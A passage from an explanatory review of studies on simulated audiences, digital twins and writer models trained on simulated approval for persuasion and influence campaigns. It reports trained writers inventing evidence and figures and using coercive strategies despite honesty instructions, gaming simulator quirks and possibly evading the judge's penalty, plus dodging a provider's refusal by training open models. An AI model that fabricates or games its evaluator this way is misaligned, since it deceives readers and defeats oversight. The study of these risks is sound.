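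Defenders of simulated audiences can object that the posters' verdicts are unreliable, so even a model that correctly predicted every change of mind would sometimes disagree with the record. A reply may change someone's mind without earning a delta, because the poster forgot to award one or had stopped reading. Some posters changed their minds after several more exchanges with the same person, and the data can count the opening reply as a failure. Posters also award deltas for both substantial concessions and complete reversals.

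The objection is right, but only a very large amount of noise could account for the result. Most errors probably run in one direction, since posters have little reason to award a delta they do not mean. If 30% of the replies recorded as failures had really changed the poster's mind, a perfect judge would accept every recorded success and 30% of the recorded failures, giving a kappa of 0.70. GPT-5.5's gap of 17.8 points would then be about 25 points when measured against the true verdicts. For noise alone to lower a perfect judge's kappa to 0.178, 82% of the recorded failures would have to be unrecorded successes.

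Random errors in the record cannot easily explain the novelty result either. They would pull the posters' odds ratio towards 1, so the true preference for new material is probably stronger than the measured ratio of 1.15. These errors do help explain why the models agree with one another more than with people, because deltas that posters forgot to award don't affect a comparison between two models.

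It would be fairer to compare the models with other people, but Chen and colleagues did not ask human readers to predict the same verdicts. Strangers who knew only the post might do little better than GPT-5.5. If so, the models would look less deficient at predicting people's verdicts, but the campaign would still be sending the wrong message to a large share of its recipients.

### Adding facts about the person

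The models in the ChangeMyView test had no information about the posters beyond the post each had written. Campaigns often have more, from voter files, earlier surveys or years of social media activity. Campaigns could use this information to build digital twins, each a simulation of one real person based on that person's data. Two large projects have measured how much the extra information helps, with different results.

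Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of people by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared the answers of 1,784 participants with those of their twins on 164 outcomes, including willingness to share an article and attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

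In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI voice interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their life stories to their political views. The participants also completed surveys, economic games and experiments. A later revision of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to play the participants. The paper's main test is whether the model picks the same answers as the person it plays on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

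Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues measure accuracy differently, so the numbers below can be compared only within a column. Peng and colleagues measure how close the twin's answer is to the person's, relative to the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Park and colleagues count exact matches.

| What the prediction uses | Peng and colleagues: closeness, 0 to 1 | Park and colleagues: exact matches |
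|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 35% |
| Nothing about the individual | 0.734 (model without a persona) | 59.3% (most common answer) |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 60.4% |
| Full data on the individual | 0.748 | 72.8% |

In Peng and colleagues' data, adding hundreds of answers to 14 demographic facts did not measurably improve the twins' accuracy. It did help the twins capture differences between people, raising the average correlation between twins and people across participants from 0.145 to 0.20. As in the flu example, predictions can have the right order and the wrong values. If two people with similar demographics answer 2 and 4, twins that both answer 3 are each off by one point, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who scored higher.

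Choosing whom to target requires ranking people by how receptive they are, and a correlation of 0.20 is weak for that purpose. If answers followed a bell curve, a person whom the twin placed in the more receptive half of the audience would belong there only about 56% of the time. Correlations were lower still on political questions and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, which influence campaigns often address. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

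One problem is that twins stay too close to the underlying model. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own. When twins did move away from that default, their answers depended heavily on demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin answering as an average woman rather than as the individual woman it is supposed to represent.

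Park and colleagues' twins did much better. To measure how consistent people are, the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Twins with interview and survey data matched their person's answers 72.8% of the time, closing about two-thirds of the gap between twins with only demographics and that benchmark. These twins also agreed with their own person more often than with a generic simulation (73% to 64%), while twins with only demographics agreed more often with the generic simulation.

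An earlier version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85%, which is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The current twins would score 92% on that measure. But predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%, so a twin can score high while capturing little about the individual.

The two projects' results probably differ largely because they asked different kinds of questions, and also because one used a newer model. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family, which people also discuss in a long interview about their lives. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions put people in situations that their earlier answers did not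 describe.

A tailored message also puts the person in a new situation, and the closest tests in Park and colleagues' study are less encouraging. In economic games played for real money, twins given interview and survey data predicted people's choices with an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was slightly worse than using demographics alone (0.27) or assigning everyone the average choice (0.28). In five experiments, the fully informed twins overstated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, an improvement on 8.2 with demographics, but these are still errors about the average participant. Knowing someone's opinions makes it easier to predict what they will say about a familiar subject, but that falls short of knowing what would change their mind.

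Twins can be built from much less than two hours of conversation, however. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did not help, with accuracy at 59.7%. A campaign would need more than a social media biography, but perhaps not much more.

### Likes, shares and belief in false claims

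Many campaigns would settle for a like or a share instead of a changed mind. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict such reactions. A group of 1,511 Serbian adults reacted to 56 posts about politics, news, entertainment and everyday life. For each participant, 27 models received a persona drawn from the survey and predicted whether that person would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore each post.

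The predictions were right for 70.7% of the individual reactions, averaged over the five types. Predicting that nobody would show any of the reactions would have been right 79.3% of the time, because most participants did not show most of them. The simulated audience also disliked more of the posts than the real participants did (35.5% against 19.7%) and ignored fewer (17.0% against 30.3%).

In a second test, Bojić and colleagues kept only the cases where a participant had liked or disliked a post, and had the four best models predict which. GPT-5.2 was right 67.0% of the time. Always predicting a like would have been right 69.7% of the time, but would never have identified anyone who disliked a post. When GPT-5.2 predicted a dislike, it was right 46.7% of the time, whereas only 30.3% of all the reactions were dislikes. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between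 two yes-or-no variables, was 0.29. Kappa works out at about 0.28, higher than any model reached on ChangeMyView. A like mostly reflects tastes the person already has, so it should be easier to predict than a change of mind.

A much simpler program, a standard statistical model fitted to word counts from the persona and the post, did better than the language models, with a coefficient of 0.36. The comparison was uneven because the program was trained on some of the participants' real reactions, which the language models never saw. But a campaign with a record of its followers' past reactions could train a program the same way.

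Building personas from all the survey answers instead of demographics alone again added little, raising accuracy across the four models from 61.5% to 62.6%. Accuracy differed more between positive posts (67.9%) and negative ones (54.8%). Predictions would therefore be least reliable for a campaign built on anger or fear.

Sharing raises a further problem, because people pass on claims they do not believe. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, compared models with 1,571 people from two American surveys and one South Korean survey, who had rated false claims about health, climate change and pandemic politics. The models received information about each person's demographics, attitudes, habits and discussion partners. The models' answers correlated modestly with the real ones, but tied sharing too closely to belief. Among the human participants, belief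 and sharing had a correlation of 0.61 for health, 0.42 for climate and 0.34 for politics. Some people share a claim to amuse their friends or to show which side they are on, and a rehearsal would tend to miss them. The models also made little use of the information about discussion partners, a weakness that matters more once simulated people interact.

Models may also be too accurate to imitate people who fall for falsehoods. In *Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas*, Farr, Ng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B judge 2,132 headlines about COVID-19, climate change and cancer. Each model played eight personas. Five were defined by occupation, such as soldier or student, and three by outlook, such as a believer in conspiracy theories. Human annotators were about 63% accurate at identifying the false headlines. Six of the eight GPT-4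 personas and five of the eight Llama personas were more accurate than the annotators.

The GPT-4 personas matched the fact-checkers' labels more closely than they matched the human judgments, which weakens Farr and colleagues' case for using such agents in place of people. An agent that spots falsehoods people miss will poorly predict which falsehoods people believe. Peng and colleagues found the same tendency in their twins, which showed near-perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer. The headline test also compared every persona with the same general pool of annotators, so it cannot show whether the simulated soldier judged headlines as soldiers do.

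Kemp, Lancaster and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, made a closer comparison in *Verifying LLM generative agents reflect human behavior in contested information environments*. They first studied how people's personalities and backgrounds related to their decisions in a simulated online setting with disinformation, then put agents with assigned traits into the same setting. The agents could match human decisions, but this depended on the scenario, the persona settings and the choice of model. To find out which combination works for its own audience, a campaign would have to collect human answers, with the cost and exposure that a simulated audience lets it avoid.

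## Training a writer model on simulated audience approval

A campaign that can easily score drafts can also use the scores to train the model that writes them. It trains the model until most of its letters are the kind the simulated audience prefers, rather than picking the best of five. El and Zou (2025) did this for sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts in *Moloch's Bargain*. The trained models won more approval from the simulated audience, but in most cases they also misled readers more often, even though their instructions told them to stick to the facts. The title is El and Zou's name for gaining competitive success by giving up honest and safe behaviour.

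### How the training works

The writers were two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. El and Zou gave them real descriptions of electronic products on Amazon, biographies of candidates for Congress, and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each writer produced two drafts from each source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 personas, each of whom commented on the drafts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The personas came from a collection that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

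Rejection fine-tuning keeps the draft that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning the writer produced before it, and discards the other. The writer then trains on the winners as if they were model answers, which means minimising this loss:

L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

Here a is the source text, m_y is the winning draft, and π_θ(m_y | a) is the probability that a writer model with weights θ produces that draft from that source. E is the average over the training pairs. The loss falls as the winning drafts become more probable. Losing drafts do not appear in the formula, so the model learns only by imitating winners.

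A vote does not show which part of a pitch the personas liked, but their comments might. Text feedback, El and Zou's own method, therefore also trains the writer to predict the comments:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ E[Σᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here tᵢ is the comment from persona i, m₁ and m₂ are the two drafts, and the sum runs over all 20 personas. The constant λ sets the weight of the comments. El and Zou set it to 1, so each comment counts as much as the winning draft.

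Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, so almost any campaign could use the method. When El and Zou tried GPT-4o-mini as the writer, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election job but accepted the other two. No provider can reject the job when someone trains an open model on their own machine.

A campaign can also revise the writer model's instructions instead of changing its weights. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) describes a system called TextBO that does this. It generates an advertising image, has a model rate the image's effectiveness from 1 to 5 in the role of each of 200 personas, edits the instructions and tries again. O'Keefe found this form of pretest close to useless when people gave the ratings.

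### Gains and harms side by side

El and Zou tested the writers on 1,024 new sources per task. The trained and untrained versions competed for the same simulated audience, so a 50% win rate means no gain. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for several harms. In the table, RFT is rejection fine-tuning and TFB is text feedback. The last three columns give the percentage of messages with the harm, followed by the relative change.

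| Task | Writer | Wins, RFT / TFB | Harm | Untrained | RFT | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) |
| Elections | Qwen | as above | Populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12%) | 29.87 (+12%) |
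| Elections | Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
| Elections | Llama | as above | Populist language | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+8%) |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) |
| Social media | Qwen | as above | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |
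| Social media | Llama | as above | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |

Some of these changes look bigger as percentages than they are. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but that is an increase from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15, which could be chance. Qwen's social media disinformation rose more substantially with text feedback, from about 17 posts to 49. Populist language in Qwen's campaign statements grew by only 12%, but this meant 34 more statements because it was already common.

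Approval and harm did not always rise together. After training, Llama's social media posts won the simulated audience's approval more often and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but gained almost no additional approval.

The "disinformation" label also covers only numbers and statistics that the source does not contain. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the writer trained with text feedback put the toll at 80. A true figure from outside the source would count too, but a false claim without a number would not. El and Zou treat populist language as a harm because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, though it can be sincere. In their check of 20 messages per harm, GPT-4o's labels matched human ones on 18, except for unsafe encouragement, where they matched on 16.

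El and Zou repeated the study with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The writers' average gains were larger in every task. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose for both writers under both training methods. Changes in the other harms were less consistent. On average, election disinformation was unchanged and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

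This second study also shows roughly how much the rates vary without any training. The untrained writers had no contact with either audience, yet the untrained Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one study and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. A change of one or two points in a single row of the table is therefore weak evidence. The rises in misrepresentation and populist language are more convincing because they recur in all eight comparisons. Qwen's rise in disinformation with text feedback is also more convincing because it is large and reached 4.79% in both studies.

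The paper's abstract makes the tradeoff look neater than it is, because it mostly pairs gains and harms from different training runs. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales against a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the harm from Llama with text feedback. Its election figures combine Llama's gain with Qwen's harms. Only the social media figures, a gain of 7.5 points and a 189% rise in disinformation, come from the same run. Total sales also could not increase, because every persona had to buy one of two products, so a writer could only take customers from its rival.

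### Why deception grows when nobody asks for it

El and Zou instructed every writer to stay faithful to its source, but the training never checked whether they did. The personas read the two drafts but not the source, so when a pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, they could not know that the writer had invented the material. If a detail like this helps a pitch win, the pitch becomes a training example. That example includes the instruction to be faithful, so the writer learns to embellish when asked for accuracy.

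Even a slight audience preference for drafts with invented figures is enough to make them more common. If 2% of drafts contain an invented figure and those drafts beat honest ones 60% of the time, they make up about 2 × 2% × 0.6 = 2.4% of the winners. One round of training on winners raises the rate by a fifth, and five rounds would bring it to about 5%.

By the same arithmetic, selection cannot explain everything El and Zou found. Even if every draft with an invented figure won, the share of such drafts would only double in one round, but Qwen's rate nearly tripled under text feedback. Learning to predict the comments may have pushed the writer towards a dramatic style that makes invented figures more likely, or the fine-tuning itself may have made its drafts less faithful to their sources. Training a writer on randomly chosen drafts would help to distinguish these explanations, but El and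 Zou compare the trained writers only with the untrained ones and with each other.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger effect with more intensive training. The study used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The writer, a Qwen model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor and could use only the evidence on a fixed list. After each of three exchanges, a larger Qwen model playing a juror stated the probability that it would convict. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the writer for raising that probability.

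Before training, the smaller writer moved a stubborn juror's probability of conviction from 0.10 to an average of 0.59, and the larger one moved it to an average of 0.47. After 100 training steps, both reached 0.96. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. The writers also invented more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

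Training the writer model against a stubborn simulated juror produced false information in nearly all trials, compared with 73% for a neutral juror. A campaign that trains its writer on simulated opponents should therefore expect more fabrication than one that uses simulated undecided people.

Across 8,800 conversations, Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, pressure to change one's belief and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift. Logical appeals were also associated with a larger shift. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, so training favoured whichever one the writer model happened to find first.

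Some of the fabrication was not deliberate. Wei and colleagues took claims that the writers had invented and asked the writers whether each was true. Claims from late in training were easier to recognise as false, but writers became worse at recognising false claims as their training went on. Teaching the writers to spot fabrications made them nearly perfect at it, but they used misleading or coercive strategies about as often as before.

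Better instructions had little lasting effect. Wei and colleagues gave the writer models definitions of the acceptable and unacceptable strategies, which reduced the use of unacceptable ones at first, but the effect faded during training. The models' reasoning sometimes included statements that a strategy was off limits shortly before they used it.

Subtracting a penalty for each unacceptable strategy from the reward worked better. After 200 steps, this had cut the use of these strategies by 57% for the smaller writer and 55% for the larger one. It also made the writers less persuasive than in the original runs, with the juror's shift growing by only 27% and 26%, compared with 76% and 132%. A campaign that cares only about results has little reason to accept that loss of persuasiveness. The reductions may also overstate the improvement, because the model that played the juror also detected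 the misconduct and set the penalty. A writer could have lowered its penalty by misleading in ways that this model does not notice.

### The test on people

El and Zou checked one of their results with human readers. They showed participants two pitches for each of 49 products, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained writer's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time.

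The improvement is probably real, but the test was too small to reliably establish a difference of this size. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 53.0% to 59.4% for the trained writer's share of the vote. But the choices came from a small group of people judging the same few products. If the true share varied between products with a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would be about 51% to 61.5%.

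The test also provides almost no evidence about deception. Only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches contained a misrepresentation, so the sample of 49 probably included one or two. People may have preferred its pitches because they were clearer or livelier. El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and may punish a false claim, which their simulated customers had little chance to do.

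It is also unclear whether the gain depended on simulating the audience accurately. The panel, which included Dorothy from Kansas, was an odd model of online shoppers, but it still predicted their preferences well. The simplest explanation is that the training improved qualities that nearly any reader likes. El and Zou also suggest that a simulated audience may favour text that resembles its own style. They could have tested whether the personas contributed anything by training another writer on the verdicts of a single generic reader, which did better than a panel of personas in Maiorano's headline tests.

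El and Zou did not test whether real people also prefer the trained writers' campaign statements or social media posts. The election result may well not transfer to real voters, who usually know the candidates' parties and often have a firm preference between them. The simulated voters chose between two candidates after reading a paragraph about each.

Participants also said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, without buying anything. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that asking people how effective a message is may overstate how much it persuades, partly because the situation is hypothetical. A test of behaviour would look more like the ten-week trial in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either an ad-writing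 model trained on how real advertisements had performed or an earlier version. A test of lasting belief would need to question people again weeks later.

### When the writer learns the simulator's quirks

El and Zou trained the writer model for only one pass through the data and gained a few points. Good transfer to real people after so little training does not mean that longer training would keep improving the model's results with them.

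Suppose the health department from the flu example trains a letter writer on simulated residents. Giving the address of a free clinic raises both simulated and real intentions by 3 points, but a letter needs the address only once. Each sentence saying the vaccine is safe adds another point with simulated residents. With real residents, the first such sentence also adds a point, but each additional one sounds defensive and subtracts a point. A letter with the address and one reassurance therefore gains 4 points with both audiences. Training keeps adding reassurances because they raise the simulated score. A letter with five gains 8 points with simulated residents and none with real ones.

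Training a writer model on simulated audience approval can lead to over-optimisation. Early in training, the easiest improvements tend to be real ones that any reader would appreciate. Once those run out, the writer can raise its score only by exploiting differences between simulated and real readers. A test on people after the first stage would show the gains carrying over fully to real readers, and only another test would reveal the later decline.

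Ordinary simulated audiences have quirks that a writer could exploit in this way. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had six persuaders argue with simulated people over 27 claims. Five were leading language models, and the sixth was a fixed script that only restated the claim, or its denial, four times. The script came second when an ordinary model played the other person, and first when that model also received a description of how the person's beliefs fit together. In one conversation, GPT-5 hardly moved the simulated person when it argued that governments should not have the right to censor the internet, while the script moved them by 89 points out of 100.

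Moore and colleagues did not test the script on people, who might also have been slightly swayed by repetition. They did record how 84 people's opinions changed while GPT-5 argued with them. About half barely changed their opinions, and the rest shifted early and then partly shifted back. A persuader that does well by repeating itself is therefore probably exploiting the simulator. Chen and colleagues found that models have other preferences that people do not share, such as a tendency to discount new material, and training could exploit those too.

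*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a similar result outside persuasion, in agents that learned to complete tasks for simulated users. An agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards than one trained with a more varied user, but became worse at the actual tasks. It had apparently learned which phrasings got a favourable reply. Making the simulated users more varied helped.

Another remedy is to make the simulated person more realistic. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users, so that an agent has less to exploit. Moore and colleagues built a simulated person whose beliefs follow explicit rules. The program stores a probability for the disputed claim and for several supporting beliefs, and adjusts them according to the arguments it receives. The repeating script ranked last against this version,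 and a language model judged its conversations to be about as humanlike as real ones. However, its average error when compared with individual people's changes of belief was 0.143, against 0.145 for the ordinary simulation, so there is still little evidence that it predicts people better.

Designers of trained persuaders already try to guard against some forms of gaming. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to persuade simulated people in conversations about health, money, work, education and relationships. After each reply, their software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, including whether they feel more open to the proposal. It records the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averages the three results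 and rewards the persuader for the change since the previous turn:

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

B_t is the average after turn t. A human pretest has no equivalent, because asking a person three questions after every message would change the conversation.

On its own, this reward would encourage the persuader to keep the other person receptive without ever asking for a decision. Liu and colleagues therefore add a larger reward for the outcome, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection. They also penalise the persuader for drifting too far from the original model. The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model and 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward.

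The persuader also worked on people simulated by models it had not trained with, so it had not merely learned what works on one model. This is weaker evidence that it would persuade real people than it seems, because models in the ChangeMyView test agreed with one another more than with the people they were imitating. A persuader can therefore succeed with several simulated audiences by exploiting a quirk the models share.

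### Trained persuaders in front of people

In *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), simulated residents and human role-players both judged a trained persuader. The system plays a fire-service operator who urges residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. Before each reply, a trained component chooses among several styles of persuasion. This component learned mainly from recorded conversations in which experimenters played the residents, so the study is not an example of training on simulated approval, but it does show whether a simulated audience can identify the better persuader.

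The comparison models were an untrained model and a model that looked up examples from the same recordings. The table shows the summed results for nine characters.

| Operator | Simulated residents persuaded | Human role-players persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| Model with examples | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) |

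The trained system, DiPS, ranked last with the simulated residents but first with the human role-players. Zhang and colleagues average success rates across characters instead of pooling the conversations, which gives the same order among the role-players: 79% for DiPS, 74% for the untrained model and 68% for the model with examples. DiPS succeeded in only two more conversations than the untrained model, and the role-players were not facing a real fire, so the results do not establish that DiPS is better. But they suggest that a team relying on the simulation could have abandoned a system at least as good as the alternatives.

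After seeing these results, Zhang and colleagues gave each simulated resident explicit needs, such as a definite plan for transport, and improved the instructions for DiPS. DiPS then came first in simulation too, at 92% against 88% for the untrained model. The revised simulation may be more realistic, but its agreement with the role-players is not independent evidence, because they already knew which ranking they were trying to reproduce.

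Simulated people can also be easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant details at the start and put up with the agent's mistakes. A persuader trained on such partners would get little practice with impatient or vague people.

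*Ψ-Bench* offers some counterevidence. A persuader model debated human participants and simulated versions of them, and received similar scores with both. However, a model judge gave those scores, and the persuader had not trained on the simulated participants, so it had no opportunity to learn their weaknesses.

Training on human reactions instead of simulated ones avoids these quirks but does not guarantee a more persuasive writer. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model in three stages and tested it on 835 people. They first trained it on text from conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to be more persuasive. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed human readers' opinions more than the other.

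Participants gave their views on ten divisive issues before and after reading the texts. Training on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage alone. The final stage, which is the closest to learning from an audience's choices, added only 0.03, which Dalmiere and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Texts from GPT-4, which had none of this training, changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

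## Running a whole campaign inside a simulated social network

In the rehearsals described so far, simulated people mostly read messages on their own. A campaign on social media also depends on which posts people see, who passes them on and how the campaign adapts. Several research groups have therefore built social networks out of agents and run campaigns inside them. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, with up to 100,000 simulated members of the public. "IO" is short for information operation, a security term for an organised influence campaign.

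### From a post to a change in belief

IO Factory has three kinds of actor. Civilians are the audience, and each has a persona, an account and a place in the network of followers. A language model chooses a civilian's next action based on what the civilian sees. Operators also have public accounts, but they work for the campaign and receive private guidance. A manager writes that guidance after reviewing the campaign's progress, but never posts. The campaign has ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading a story and evaluating the result.

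An operator's post can affect a civilian only if the civilian comes across it in their feed or search results. The software then records an exposure, and a model judge scores the post's relevance to the belief in question, the side it takes and its persuasiveness, and gives a confidence rating. A formula uses these scores to adjust the civilian's belief, which is a number from 0 to 10. An irrelevant or very weak post leaves the belief unchanged.

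Every campaign run has a matched run with the same civilians and platform rules but no operators or manager. Civilians in the matched run still read and post, so their beliefs can change too. Olejnik and colleagues subtract that change from the change in the campaign run and call the result directional lift:

L = q × [(x̄_end − x̄_start) with the campaign − (x̄_end − x̄_start) without it]

Here x̄ is the civilians' average belief, and q is 1 if the campaign is meant to raise it and −1 if it is meant to lower it. Suppose a campaign is meant to lower trust in public institutions, and average trust falls from 5.0 to 4.6 with the campaign and from 5.0 to 4.9 without it (invented figures). The lift, which is the whole campaign's treatment effect on the simulated people, is −1 × (−0.4 + 0.1) = 0.3.

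### One exposure, step by step

The update rule multiplies seven numbers:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

The table explains them, with invented values for one civilian who reads one post.

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | How persuasive the judge finds the post | 0.6 |
| τ | How much the civilian trusts the source | 0.5 |
| u | How readily this civilian's beliefs change | 1 |
| r | Weight for repetition, 1 at first sight | 1 |
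| λ | How fast this particular belief changes | 0.1 |
| d | Direction in which the post pushes | 1 |
| γ | The judge's confidence in its reading | 0.8 |

The change is 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.024, so a civilian who started at 5 moves to 5.024. If the civilian sees the same post again, r shrinks, down to a minimum that the researchers set. With a decay factor of 0.5, the second exposure would add 0.012 and the third 0.006. The rule keeps every belief between 0 and 10.

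### What the simulated campaigns achieved

Olejnik and colleagues tested two campaigns. One was meant to raise trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other to lower trust in public institutions. Each campaign had 13 matched pairs of runs, with 10,000 civilians in every run and 1,000 operators in the campaign runs. The language model was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google.

| Belief | Goal | Shift towards the goal | Exposures that changed the belief | Civilians' posts on the topic at the end |
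|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for eating insects | Raise | 0.132 | 29.3% | 1.0% |
| Trust in Russia | Raise | 0.130 | 33.5% | 2.9% |
| Trust in public institutions | Lower | 0.336 | 90.4% | 42.6% |

All three shifts were statistically significant, but they amounted to only 1.3% to 3.4% of the scale. That is a small effect for a campaign that had one operator for every ten civilians and whose operators interacted with about half the population.

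The institutions campaign did best, probably because so much of what civilians read counted as relevant. The judge processed about 597,000 exposures in that design and updated trust after 90.4% of them, so the average civilian's trust changed about 54 times. Support for eating insects changed about 15 times per civilian. The 42.6% share of posts about institutions does not measure the campaign's success, because Olejnik and colleagues did not count topics in the matched runs and civilians may often discuss public institutions even without a campaign.

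### Why the shifts measure the assumptions

Olejnik and colleagues chose the update rule and its settings themselves. Doubling λ would have moved civilians twice as far with each exposure and roughly doubled the final shifts. The simulation could not have shown which setting was more accurate, because it uses no data on how real people's beliefs change.

The direction of the result was also almost certain in advance. Operators post in support of the campaign's goal, and the rule moves civilians' beliefs towards whatever they read, so beliefs will move the intended way as long as operators follow instructions and civilians see their posts. The significance tests therefore show that the software behaves consistently across runs with different random numbers. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't make it more accurate about people.

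The rule also leaves out some human reactions. If none of the weights is negative, distrust of a source can weaken a civilian's response to a post but cannot reverse it. In the flu example, an appeal to duty made the farmer less willing to get vaccinated. No civilian in IO Factory could react that way to a post the judge had scored as favouring vaccination.

The persuasiveness score is another weak point. The judge rates the post and does not predict how a given civilian would respond. O'Keefe found that people's ratings of this kind were close to useless for ranking messages. Gemma also wrote the posts it judged, so it may have rated its own style more highly. A campaign that used the simulator to choose between two stories would learn how many civilians each one reached and which one Gemma rated more persuasive.

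In a master's thesis at Leuphana University, Burmester (2026) argues more broadly that simulations often update agents' beliefs through loose instructions to a model, rules of thumb or the agents' own reports, so it is unclear whether the results reflect human persuasion or the designer's choices.

Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness", and that any claim about the real world would need calibration against real observations. They also want to check the judge against human ratings and repeat the runs with other models.

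The tool's developers argue that it is useful for defence. A campaign run by AI agents may use a different voice for every account, so that no single post or account looks suspicious. Coordination shows in timing, the division of labour between accounts and how a story spreads, but outside researchers rarely get the platform data needed to detect these signs. In a simulation, investigators know which accounts belong to the campaign and can trace each change in belief back to a post. They can use the records to run training exercises and work out what a real campaign might look like.

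This argument is more convincing than the belief scores because most of it would hold even if the scores were meaningless. But it depends on the simulated operators behaving like real ones. A hostile planner could also use the same records to compare several campaigns and pick the one that looks least coordinated.

### How simulated groups compare with human ones

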